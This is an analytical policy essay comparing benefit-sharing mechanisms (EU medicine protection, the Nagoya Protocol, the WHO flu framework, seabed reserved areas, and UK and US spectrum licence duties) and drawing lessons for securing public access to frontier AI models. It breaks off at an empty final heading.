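The main objection was that a company cannot launch a medicine without each government's cooperation. Each country negotiates its own price and decides whether its health system will pay, and some take longer than two years. A company could apply everywhere on the first day and still lose the extra protection because one ministry was slow. A government could also use the deadline to force the price down. If a small country bought only €2 million of the medicine a year, it could refuse to agree a price until the company offered the medicine almost for free, and the company would do better to accept than to risk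 €800 million. That might be good for the country's patients, but it would make the value of the protection very hard to predict when a company decides whether to invest.

Negotiators agreed the final text in December 2025 and published it in March 2026. It drops the link between launching everywhere and extra protection. Companies keep eight years of data protection, followed by one year of market protection. They can earn another year for innovative medicines that meet two out of three conditions, as EUbusiness reports. Access now depends on a separate provision, article 56a, which lets each country require a company to supply a protected medicine in sufficient quantities for its patients. The negotiators added safeguards to stop traders from using the provision to buy medicines in countries where they are cheap and resell them where they are expensive.

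The EU has therefore replaced an automatic condition with a power that, like march-in rights, somebody has to decide to use. It may work better than march-in rights have, because a national health ministry has patients who need the medicine, whereas NIH had to protect its relations with the companies that develop its inventions. But a small country may hesitate to give orders to a company whose other medicines it needs. There will be no evidence for some time, because the main regulation applies only 24 months after it enters into force. Mondaq expected formal adoption by the summer of 2026.

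### Terms for AI before the money is spent

March-in rights would do little to widen access to frontier AI, even if a public grant had paid for some of the research behind a model. They apply to patents, but a developer protects its most valuable asset, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), by keeping them secret. A competitor with a licence to every relevant patent would still have to train its own model.

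Governments control other things that developers want before they start training, such as health records and time on public supercomputers. They could ask for commitments before providing them, as NIH does with its access plans. A health service could refuse to share its records for training until the developer agreed to give hospitals free use of the resulting model, much as some flu vaccine makers promise doses in return for virus samples. The developer could still turn down the deal, so it could not complain that the government had changed the terms after it had invested. This answers most of the universities' objections to marching in over prices. But the developer's freedom to refuse also limits what the government can ask, since a developer with good data from elsewhere will reject harsh terms.

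Early terms are set before anyone knows what the model can do, so a government might copy NIH and let both sides revise the plan. But a company that no longer wants to deliver can then drag out the negotiations. During NIH's public consultation, some respondents suggested a default plan that the agency could fall back on. An AI contract could include one from the start, so that the developer would gain nothing by delaying. For example, the developer might have to reserve 1 percent of its computing capacity to run its newest model for public hospitals, unless the two sides agreed on something better.

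AstraZeneca's contract with Fiocruz shows that the wording on when a duty ends needs care. An AI developer might offer free access "during an emergency" or "until the service is profitable", and it would want to decide for itself when the emergency had ended or the service had become profitable. The contract should give a date or a figure that an auditor can check, or leave the decision to a body that does not gain from it. A government that gives something valuable in return, as Congress did with the voucher, should also hold part of it back until the developer has delivered. For example, a data centre could receive half of its fast grid connection when it opens and the rest after hospitals have had a year of the promised use.

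A government can use some powers only after a model is built, because the model may have a use that nobody thought to put in the contract. If a model proved unusually good at spotting sepsis, for example, a health ministry would want hospitals to have it quickly, whatever the developer had agreed to three years earlier. A law could give the ministry the power to make that happen. To avoid the problems march-in rights have had, the law would need to define an unreasonable price, set a deadline of perhaps 90 days for answering a petition, and let hospitals use the model while the developer appealed. The developer would also need to know before training that the power existed and how much it would be paid if the ministry used it.

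## Treaties that trade access for a share: genes, viruses and the seabed

A health ministry can enforce its terms on companies that do business in its own country. Getting a company to share its gains with people abroad is harder. Governments have tried to do this through treaties covering the genes of wild species, samples of flu viruses and the minerals of the deep seabed.

### How the Nagoya Protocol works

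The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010) lets a country demand a share of what companies earn from research on its plants, animals and microbes. It took effect in 2014 and has 142 parties, not including the United States.

Suppose a Swiss cosmetics company wants to study a shrub that grows in Cameroon. It first asks Cameroon's national authority for prior informed consent, meaning advance permission based on knowledge of what the company plans to do. This consent lasts a year, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), and allows the company to negotiate with whoever provides the shrub, such as a village. Their contract contains the "mutually agreed terms", which cover what the company will pay or do in return. Ethiopia reported one such contract with payments of $50,000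 upfront, $2,000 a year and 3.5 percent of net profits.

Once the company has the consent and the contract, it can get a permit, which is evidence of both. When Cameroon makes the permit available to an international clearing-house, the permit becomes a certificate that other countries recognise, according to the *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources and Benefit Sharing Fact Sheet* (2022).

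The last step takes place in Switzerland, because Cameroon cannot inspect a laboratory in Basel. Parties are supposed to set up checkpoints, offices that ask companies where their genetic material came from. Switzerland uses its intellectual property office. The European Union collects one declaration from researchers and another at the final stage of product development. A checkpoint can catch a company that never asked for consent, but it does not collect royalties. If the company stopped paying, the village would have to enforce the contract itself, probably against a firm with far better lawyers.

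### What the permits have brought in

By March 2026, 64 of the 142 parties had issued permits, though some were ordinary export permits. Only 65 had a checkpoint, and 34 had published a certificate. A company can therefore take a species from a country that issues no permits and use it in one that has no checkpoint.

The CBD Secretariat estimates that 23 countries have received a total of about $53 million since the Protocol took effect. India, Costa Rica and South Africa received more than four-fifths of it. The total is rough, because some countries gave different figures in different reports. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, made their own count and reached $54 million, or a little over $6 million a year.

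One large company can spend that much following the rules. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put the usual cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, with a few companies above $10 million. Their firm sells advice on these rules, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a related UN fund, so their estimate is not independent. But even if the true cost were only $100,000 per company, a hundred companies would spend more on compliance than all the countries receive.

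Money is also a poor measure of what some countries gain. Fifty-nine parties reported other benefits, mostly shared research results, joint publications and training. In Ethiopia, an agreement to sell products from East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that pumps water to a village. Some of the scientific benefits might have come without a treaty, since researchers often work with local colleagues and publish their results anyway.

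The payments may grow as products reach the market. Costa Rica told the Secretariat that its early agreements with drug companies had brought in little, and that cosmetics and food supplements earn money sooner. Demanding a large share can leave a country with nothing. Peru asks for 15 percent of net sales for the use of traditional knowledge. It reported that companies consider this too high, which may be why it has had trouble reaching agreements.

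Most permits are for non-commercial research, so much of the paperwork falls on scientists who have no profits to share. In 2018, biologists from 35 countries complained in *Science* that national access laws were obstructing research on the species the Convention was meant to protect. Authorities told the Secretariat that they lack specialists in genetics, biotechnology and contract negotiation, which makes delays likely. The amount of research lost is hard to estimate because projects that never started leave no record.

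### Gene sequences that need no permit

The Swiss company may not need the shrub. If a university has sequenced the shrub's genes and posted the results in a public database, the company can download the sequence, order a synthetic copy of a useful gene and put it into yeast. The company collects nothing in Cameroon, so there is no obvious moment at which to ask for a permit.

Countries dispute whether the Protocol covers such data. In 2018 the EU argued that "access to information is not equivalent to access to genetic resources" (IP-Watch, 2018), and the United States took a similar view. Many countries that are rich in wild species disagree. Of the 22 countries where Van Vooren and Gevrenova found any monetary benefits, 14 have laws that cover sequences as well as physical samples.

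Enforcing a separate permit for every genetic sequence would be impractical. A laboratory comparing one gene across 5,000 species would have to trace each sequence to its country of origin and negotiate with dozens of governments. Countries therefore agreed at a 2024 summit in Cali, Colombia, to set up a common fund, which opened in February 2025.

The Cali Fund asks companies that benefit from sequence data to pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. It targets drug, cosmetics, biotechnology, breeding and other companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profits. A company with $1.5 billion in profits and $10 billion in revenue would pay $15 million based on profits or $10 million based on revenue. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

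These rates are only suggestions; the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, describes the contributions as "indicative". The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000 from one company, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 its receipts had reached $7,085, from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

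Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. No country had a law that rewarded payment. Companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again to a country whose own law covers sequences. This fear is reasonable because the fund's rules leave national laws in force. The main international association of drug companies says the fund is based on a misunderstanding of how companies discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the association lobbied for a "radical rethink".

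At the next summit, in Yerevan in October 2026, ministers had to consider whether companies should pay on their total revenue or only on products that use sequence data, according to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. Payments based on total revenue are simpler to check. Under the product-based option, which may seem fairer, each company would decide for itself which of its products used the data.

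The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and left other ways of paying to a working group. It also supported a trial of yearly certificates for contributors, though these are worth little until countries accept them in place of their own permits. Under the draft, the fund could pay out before the next summit only if it held $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had received. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan and will meet again in 2028.

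The Cali Fund has a benefit, recipients and a form of proof, but nobody withholds anything from a company that refuses to pay, so contributions are voluntary. The high-seas biodiversity treaty, in force since January 2026, addresses this problem by charging governments. Until its members agree on other payments, developed countries owe an annual sum equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget, even if their companies have sold nothing made from marine genes.

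### Flu samples in exchange for vaccine

The World Health Organization (WHO) has much more to bargain with, because flu viruses keep changing and vaccine makers need the new ones. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had many human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories. It objected that it gave its viruses away and companies then used them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

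Under the Framework, national laboratories send samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's network, which studies them and prepares strains suitable for making vaccines. A manufacturer that wants these materials must sign a standard contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two of six commitments:

- Donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO.
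- Reserve at least 10 percent for WHO to buy at an affordable price.
- Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment.
- Reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price.
- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms.
- License its technology to those manufacturers, or to WHO, without royalties.

WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5 to 20 percent. Makers of diagnostic tests choose one commitment from a different list, and universities only have to consider contributing. A manufacturer signs once, before any pandemic, and the contract covers the samples it receives later, whereas under the Nagoya system it might need a new negotiation for each country and species.

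The vaccine commitments apply to "real-time" production, so a company that makes 20 million doses a week and owes WHO 10 percent must supply 2 million doses that week, while other buyers are also waiting. The timing matters because otherwise a company could serve its richest customers first and deliver WHO's share after demand had collapsed. Something like this happened in the 2009 flu pandemic, when rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine in advance. WHO eventually distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but deliveries did not start until 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the world.

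Companies that use WHO's network also owe WHO a total of $28 million a year, which they divide among themselves. WHO set the total at about half of the network's running costs. The companies have paid well over $200 million since 2012, several times what the Nagoya Protocol has brought in. Most of the companies' money pays for laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in countries that need them, and WHO keeps the rest for use in a pandemic.

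More than a dozen vaccine and antiviral makers have signed, and WHO has estimated that they promised more than 400 million doses of vaccine. That would cover about 5 percent of the world's population with one dose each, or half as many people with two. It could still protect most health workers in poor countries in the first months.

Nobody knows whether these doses would arrive, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. In 2009 Australia made the vaccine maker CSL meet domestic needs before it exported doses to the United States. If a government did the same with doses promised to WHO, WHO would have a claim against the manufacturer, but arbitration would be too slow to help patients.

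The Framework also has a gap like the one in the Nagoya Protocol. The contract applies to physical samples, but a company can begin work on an mRNA vaccine with only the virus's genetic sequence. Manufacturers need viruses for some kinds of vaccine and for testing, so WHO still has leverage, but it will have less if more companies can work from published data alone.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

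In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the bargain to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of this share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The Agreement leaves the terms of access to an annex, which the Assembly must adopt before governments can sign the Agreement. Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

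Negotiators were supposed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2026, but a profile published with Van Vooren's article that July describes them as still "teasing out the technical details". Van Vooren has advised drug companies throughout the talks.

The dispute is largely about what a company must agree to before it can use a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Many developing countries want every user to register and accept a standard contract first. They also want benefits in health emergencies short of a pandemic, and licences to let their own factories make the products. European governments and the drug industry have resisted conditions that could slow research. They want open access to sequence data for scientists, and more freedom for manufacturers to decide what they promise.

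Fast access to genetic sequences matters: in January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. But the Cali Fund's receipts suggest that companies will pay little for data they have already downloaded for free. Registration could take a researcher two minutes, so it need not cause much delay. It would be harder to stop a registered user from passing the sequence to many others.

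Governments could solve this by attaching the duty to the product instead of the data. Anyone could use a sequence without signing anything, but a company would need a contract with WHO before it could sell a pandemic vaccine to a participating country, wherever it had found the sequence. This would work only if health ministries were willing to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, so the company would have to sign long before one started.

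The United States left WHO in January 2026 and will not be bound by the annex. An American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO, but its government would have no treaty duty to let the doses leave the country.

### Reserved areas on the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters to be "the common heritage of mankind". To explore or mine there, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state that belongs to the Convention. Much of the interest is in the Pacific, where potato-sized nodules on the ocean floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

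The Convention gives poorer countries a share of the seabed itself as well as a share of the money. An applicant from a developed country has to find an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. The applicant gets the other part.

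The Authority need not know as much about nodules as the applicant does. A company that put all the best nodules in one part would risk losing them, so it has a reason to divide the area evenly. It must also hand over its survey data, which saves the next miner an expensive search. For some other types of deposit, the applicant can instead offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture.

Reserving part of the seabed for developing countries does not give them the ships or expertise to mine it, and a foreign company can gain access through a local subsidiary. The Metals Company, based in Canada, did this through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. The two countries can earn fees and royalties, but the company would keep most of the profits, so the rule does not ensure that local people benefit.

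The original Convention tried to close this gap with a duty to transfer technology. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable mining equipment and know-how on the open market, a contractor had to supply its own on fair and reasonable commercial terms. The duty also extended to developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved area. Contractors would have been paid, but they could not have refused to supply a competitor.

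The United States rejected the Convention's mining rules under President Reagan, and other industrial countries also stayed out, partly because of this duty. In 1994 governments adopted an agreement that removed it. The Enterprise and developing countries now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority can only ask contractors and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also dropped limits on production and the obligation to fund the Enterprise's first mine.

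Developing countries gave up the strongest form of sharing, and the concessions brought in most of the industrial countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, the member developing countries most wanted, signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the Convention.

### The American route around the Authority

A US law of 1980 allows the government to license American companies to mine the deep seabed. Congress presented it as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect for the United States, but that never happened. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under this law. Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific.

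By then the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not finished the rules for commercial mining, so it had no royalties to share after three decades of work. The delay strengthened the company's case for leaving, though many governments had reasons to be slow. Scientists know little about life on the deep seabed, and dozens of countries want a pause or a ban on mining it.

The Authority's secretary-general and many member states objected that no country can license these minerals on its own. The United States replies that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that it never accepted the Convention's limits. In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration sped up the American route by letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

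A company with an American permit would owe the Authority no royalty and would not have to offer it a reserved area. Trump's order did ask officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing arrangement was feasible. But a country that sets up its own arrangement can decide who receives a share and can stop paying when it likes.

The Convention's members still have some leverage, because they must not recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside its rules. The Metals Company works with firms in two member countries. Its main engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and it has arranged for a Japanese firm to process nodules. If Switzerland and Japan refused to allow this work, the company would need another ship and another smelter, but the two countries would lose business and risk a dispute with Washington.

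### Bargaining over access to AI

An AI treaty would need to control something that developers cannot easily copy or replace. Health records are a weaker basis for a bargain than they seem, because once a developer has a copy, the country that supplied them loses much of its leverage, as Cameroon does once its shrub's genes are in a public database. A health service could keep more control by making the developer train on its records inside a secure public computing centre and releasing the finished model only after the developer signs a supply contract. Computing power is a better basis because developers use it up and have to keep coming back for more, which makes it more like flu viruses than gene sequences.

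Few countries control enough computing power to bargain alone. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of those chips. Most other countries could offer only land, electricity, data or customers. A developer can usually find these elsewhere, so a group of countries would get better terms than any one of them.

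Such a group should copy WHO's standard contract, so that countries with few lawyers who understand AI don't have to negotiate separately with every large developer, and developers don't have to meet a different definition of "favourable terms" in each country. The contract could offer a few options, such as free model use for public hospitals, cheap computing power for universities or training for local engineers. The options would have to cost developers about the same, or most would choose the cheapest. WHO limits this problem by requiring vaccine and drug makers to choose two options, but the two cheapest may still be worth less together than one expensive option.

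The seabed rule for dividing an area could make some of these promises easier to check. If a data centre owed universities 2 percent of its computing capacity, its operator could divide the whole site into 50 blocks and let the universities choose one. An operator that put old chips in some blocks and new chips in others would lose a block of new ones. Officials would not need to define a good chip, but they would have to make sure the operator did not change the blocks after the universities chose.

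A treaty on AI would also have to work if the United States refused to join, since most of the leading developers are based there. Milder terms might not persuade it to join, as developing countries found in 1994. Contracts with the companies themselves could continue without the US government, just as an American vaccine maker can still promise doses to WHO. But the government can stop a developer from delivering, as it did with its export order to Anthropic. Under that order, a hospital abroad would have lost access even if it had a valid contract.

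The hospital would be safer if the contract required the developer to run the promised model in a data centre in the hospital's own country. A foreign government could still stop updates, but it would find it harder to cut off a model already in use. But every additional site with a copy of the model's weights is another place they could be stolen from. For a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, that risk may outweigh the benefit of a secure supply. An older or smaller model that can read scans and draft letters would be a better choice for a local copy, and it would give most hospitals much of what they need.

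## Radio spectrum and broadcasting: duties written into licences

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license frequencies and bar anyone without a licence from using them. A mobile phone company cannot run a national network without such a licence. Governments have used this power to make phone companies serve places that would lose them money, and to make broadcasters show programmes that advertisers would not pay for.

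Low radio frequencies travel further and get through walls better, while high ones can carry more data, according to *4G radio spectrum auction* (2014), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending. Governments often sell licences by auction. The office's earlier report, *The auction of radio spectrum for the third generation of mobile telephones*, recommends auctions where demand exceeds supply and the seller has little idea what the asset is worth. The sale it examined, in 2000, raised £22.5 billion.

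### A duty to reach 98 percent of people indoors

In 2013 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, auctioned frequencies suited to 4G. One lot came with a coverage duty, and the operator O2 bought it. The wording, in Ofcom's *4G Coverage Obligation Notice of Compliance Verification Methodology* (2012), shows what a coverage duty has to specify:

- **Whom or what to cover.** O2 had to serve an area where 98 percent of the UK's population lives, including at least 95 percent of the population of each of its four nations.
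- **The standard of service.** People indoors had to be able to download at 2 megabits per second, with 90 percent confidence.
- **The date.** The deadline was 31 December 2017, and O2 had to maintain the coverage afterwards.

The fourth element is a penalty. Ofcom can fine an operator that breaks its licence or, in serious cases, revoke the licence.

The minimum for each nation stopped O2 from saving money by serving one of them poorly. Northern Ireland has less than 3 percent of the UK's population, so O2 could otherwise have met the UK-wide target while leaving out about two-thirds of the people there.

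Two other details made the duty easier to meet. The duty covered indoor locations only where the walls weakened an 800-megahertz signal by no more than 13.2 decibels, which leaves about 5 percent of its power. Someone in a stone farmhouse with thicker walls might get no signal, and O2 would still comply. O2 also had to meet the speed requirement only when the network was "lightly loaded", which Ofcom took to mean one person using the local mast. A village where 50 people stream films every evening could get much less than 2 megabits per second without O2 breaching the duty.

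Ofcom planned to use a computer model to check whether O2 had met the duty, because it could not visit every home. O2 would supply the position, height, direction and power of its transmitters. For each point where people live, the model would take the 20 nearest masts, find the strongest signal after allowing for hills, trees and buildings, and estimate the interference from the others. If the signal was good enough in 90 percent of simulated cases, everyone at that point would count as served.

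Ofcom amended the method in 2017 and announced the result in March 2018. In the letter *O2’s data coverage obligation* (Marnick, 2018), the head of Ofcom's spectrum group told O2 that it had complied. Ofcom had relied on O2's own data and on tests of how O2 produced them.

It is less clear how much of this coverage resulted from the licence duty. The National Audit Office reported that by early 2014 both O2 and Vodafone expected to reach the required level in 2015, two years before O2's deadline. Vodafone had no such duty, so competition might have produced much of the coverage anyway. But the two companies shared masts, and Vodafone may have extended its coverage that far only because O2 had to.

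### What a coverage duty costs the public

If a bidder values a licence at £500 million and a coverage duty would cost it £120 million, it will bid at most £380 million. If it would otherwise have paid the full £500 million, the public gives up £120 million in revenue to get the coverage. Such duties attract ministers because this cost does not appear in any budget, but the money could have paid for hospitals or for masts that the government commissioned itself.

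A bidder subtracts only the net cost of a coverage duty from the most it would bid for the licence. If the licence would be worth £500 million to it without the duty, and meeting the duty costs £120 million but wins it customers worth £30 million in profit, the net cost is £90 million and it can bid up to £410 million. Some auctions charge the winner only enough to beat its rivals, but the duty still reduces auction revenue. If the next-highest bidder values the licence at £450 million without the duty and would face a net cost of £120 million, the price falls from £450 million to £330 million.

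The 2013 bids give a rough idea of what companies expected O2's duty to cost. Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz spectrum* records that Vodafone bid £33 million less for a package containing the lot with the duty than for one with the same amount of 800-megahertz spectrum and no duty. The cheaper package also had slightly less higher-frequency spectrum, so the duty may account for only part of the difference. The National Audit Office doubted that every bid reflected a company's true valuation. Even so, £33 million is small compared with the £550 million that O2 paid, and it is consistent with both companies' expectation that they would reach 98 percent early.

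Covering land costs much more than covering people, because a mast on a moor may serve only a few houses. Ofcom's December 2018 consultation paper, *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum bands*, proposed two duties for the next auction, each requiring an operator to cover 90 percent of the UK's land. Ofcom expected a typical operator to reach only 82 percent without a duty. It estimated that closing the gap would take 500 to 1,000 new masts at about £340,000 each over 20 years, or £170 million to £340 million in total. It put the benefits of the duties at £400 million to £500 million or more.

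Ofcom planned to offer coverage duties separately from the frequencies. A bidder that accepted a duty would get a discount of up to £300 million to £400 million on whatever spectrum it bought. If several operators wanted the same duty, they would compete by accepting a smaller discount. This design is better than the 2013 one because everyone can see what the public is paying for coverage, and the operator that can provide it most cheaply is likely to win.

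### The Shared Rural Network

The auction never tested this design, because the operators offered instead to share masts in the countryside and accept new duties in licences they already held. In its final version, Ofcom's *Award of the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum bands* drops the duties from the auction and says the operators' plan will deliver better coverage. The government signed the agreement, known as the Shared Rural Network, in March 2020. The network would cost about £1 billion, roughly half of it public money. Each of the four operators had to cover 88 percent of the UK's land by 30 June 2024 at its own expense, and 90 percent by 31 January 2027 with public funding.

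Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network Coverage Obligations* (2024) explains how Ofcom checked whether operators had met the first deadline. Coverage meant that someone outdoors could make a 90-second call without interruption and download at 2 megabits per second. Ofcom divided the country into about 24 million squares, each 100 metres across, and counted those where the operators' models predicted a strong enough signal. It then sent vehicles with scanners along about 18,000 miles of road to compare the predictions with measured signals.

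The predictions were good on average. For every operator, the median error on the main frequency band was less than 1.5 decibels, well within the 3 that Ofcom allowed. Predictions for single squares were much less reliable. Their errors had a standard deviation of 8.6 decibels, so a signal could easily be seven times stronger or weaker than predicted. These errors largely cancel out over millions of squares, but people who live where the signal is much weaker than predicted may still have poor coverage. Ofcom accepts in *Coverage obligations in the 700 MHz and 3.6-3.8 GHz spectrum award* that testing everywhere on the ground would in principle be most accurate. Checking a sample of the companies' predictions is a sensible compromise, provided the companies do not know which roads the regulator will drive.

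EE covered 88.9 percent of the land by the deadline, Vodafone 88.7 percent and O2 88.1 percent, but Three covered only 86.5 percent. That left Three about 3,600 square kilometres short, and it also narrowly missed its separate target for Scotland. It told Ofcom that it had reached both targets by 22 August. *Shared Rural Network (SRN) Coverage Obligations* (Ofcom, 2024) reports that Ofcom's vehicles drove another 2,500 miles in October to check, and that Ofcom then decided not to take enforcement action. That was reasonable for a delay of less than eight weeks, since a fine would not have improved coverage. But operators have seen that they can miss a deadline by a few weeks without paying a penalty.

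The second stage slipped further. The operators had promised to bring a signal to areas that no network reached, amounting to at least 1 percent of the UK's land. Most of the new masts would have gone up in remote parts of Scotland, where costs rose and conservation groups objected. In June 2025 the government cut the requirement to 0.2 percent. Each operator's overall coverage target for 2027 fell from 90 to 89.2 percent, according to Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) coverage obligations*.

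The change released the operators from a promise, but it probably improved the programme. Under a duty to cover land, an empty hillside counts as much as a village street. Under the new plan, new masts go mainly where people live, work or travel, including popular walking routes, as Building Digital UK's *Update on Shared Rural Network total not-spots project* explains. The government expected to keep 68 percent of the benefits for half of the original £301 million. It also tied its payments to coverage. The operators can receive £150 million if they bring a signal to 0.3 percent of the land, but at most £106.6 million if they stop at 0.2 percent.

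Coverage has improved substantially despite early delays. When the programme began, 91 percent of the UK's land had 4G from at least one operator, and the target was 95 percent by the end of 2025. The National Audit Office's *Mobile connectivity programme behind schedule* reported that coverage had reached only 92.7 percent by autumn 2023, but the programme later met the target early. By November 2026 the figure was 96 percent, and individual operators covered 89 to 90 percent (Jackson, 2026, *50 Government funded rural 4G mobile mast upgrades now LIVE in England*). The share of land with 4G from all four operators rose from 66 percent in early 2020 to 78 percent in mid-2024.

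The programme succeeded partly because it left the method to the operators. In areas that some networks already served, operators reported to Ofcom more than 400 new shared sites, more than 300 increases in transmitter power and more than 600 smaller adjustments, such as tilting an antenna. Under a duty to build a fixed number of masts, some money would have gone to masts that nobody needed. The actual duty applies outdoors, so it did less for people at home. thinkbroadband's *Ofcom connection nations report 2025 mobile* puts indoor 4G at only 78 to 84 percent of rural premises.

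### Dish and America's fourth network

Competition is much harder to write into a licence than signal coverage, which a regulator can measure from the roadside. In 2019 the Justice Department agreed to let T-Mobile and Sprint, the third and fourth largest mobile operators in the United States, merge on terms meant to create a replacement for Sprint. Dish, a satellite television company that had bought large amounts of spectrum and left most of it unused, would become the new fourth operator. It would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, which included Boost Mobile and had about 9 million customers. It could also use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own.

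The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum, gave Dish more time to meet approaching construction deadlines in its licences. In return, Dish promised to offer 5G to at least 70 percent of the US population by 14 June 2023, and to pay up to $2.2 billion if it broke its commitments.

Dish met the 2023 deadline, but the duty only required a network that could serve 70 percent of Americans, whether or not many of them used it. Most of Dish's customers still made their calls over other companies' networks, and by the end of 2024 its Boost brand was down to about 7 million customers.

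In September 2024 the FCC moved a further set of deadlines from June 2025 to December 2026, with a possible extension to 2028. In exchange EchoStar, by then Dish's parent company, agreed to cover 80 percent of the population by the end of 2024 and to offer a cheap 5G plan nationwide. In May 2025 the new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, opened a review of whether EchoStar had met its obligations and invited comments on whether it should have received the extension. SpaceX, which wanted some of the same frequencies for its satellites, had argued that EchoStar was barely using them. EchoStar said the uncertainty had frozen its investment decisions, and it withheld interest payments to its lenders.

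EchoStar then agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion in August, and to SpaceX for about $17 billion in September and another $2.6 billion in November. After the first two deals, Carr ended the review and said that EchoStar had met its obligations. Boost kept its brand and customers but would rely mainly on AT&T's masts, and EchoStar began to shut down much of the network it had built.

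The public did not get the fourth network it was promised. For about two years it had something close to one on paper, with good coverage but few users. Dish may have been too indebted and too late to the market to succeed under any terms, and EchoStar could fairly say that the review helped to end its plans. The spectrum may also be more useful to AT&T and SpaceX than it was to Dish. But the sales were worth about $43 billion, nearly 20 times the most that Dish would have had to pay for breaking its promises. If the goal was a lasting competitor, the licences should have set out what would happen if Dish gave up, such as a payment to the public from the proceeds of any sale within ten years.

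A customer target would have been closer to the goal than a coverage target, but Dish could not have met it on its own, because customers choose their network. A strict target might also have led the company to sign people up at a loss just before the deadline and drop them afterwards.

When Ofcom auctioned spectrum in 2013, it tried to protect Britain's fourth mobile operator by reserving some for Three, the smallest of the four, or for a newcomer. Three won it at the reserve price of £225 million, and consultants calculated that the reservation cost the public £159 million in auction revenue, according to the National Audit Office. The fourth network lasted another 12 years, until Three merged with Vodafone in 2025. The competition authority allowed the merger on condition that the new company carry out an £11 billion network upgrade over eight years. Investment is easier to check than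 competition, but a company with fewer rivals may also charge customers more for the upgraded network.

### The Jetsons as educational television

American broadcasters' duties to the public concern programming rather than geographic coverage. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider, when a station applied to renew its licence, whether it had served children's "educational and informational needs". The law set no minimum number of hours, and stations had wide freedom to decide what was educational.

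In 1992 campaigners read the stations' licence renewal applications and found *The Jetsons*, *The Flintstones* and *G.I. Joe* listed as educational. One station said that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon set in the future, taught children about life in the twenty-first century. A station that made this argument may not have broken the law, because almost any story teaches a child something.

The FCC tightened its rules on children's television in 1996. A station that showed three hours a week of "core" programmes could expect quick licence renewal. To count, a programme had to have education as a significant purpose, last at least half an hour, run every week and go out between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Short clips and programmes shown at dawn no longer counted. Three hours was a guideline, but a station that fell short had to convince the full commission that it had served children in other ways, so most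 stations treated the guideline as a rule.

A requirement measured in hours still depends on which programmes qualify. Univision, the largest Spanish-language broadcaster in the United States, showed enough hours, but it listed as educational a soap opera about 11-year-old twins who swap identities, and the FCC did not accept that it was. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million to settle the FCC's investigation, a record at the time.

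Univision settled while its owners were selling the company for more than $12 billion and needed the FCC's approval to transfer its licences. The dispute over a soap opera could have delayed the sale, so paying $24 million, about 0.2 percent of the price, was an easy decision. The FCC might have waited much longer for the money if Univision had not needed its approval. Licence renewal gives a regulator similar leverage, but in the United States it comes only once every eight years, and refusing it would take a station off the air for all its viewers.

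### A coverage duty for AI

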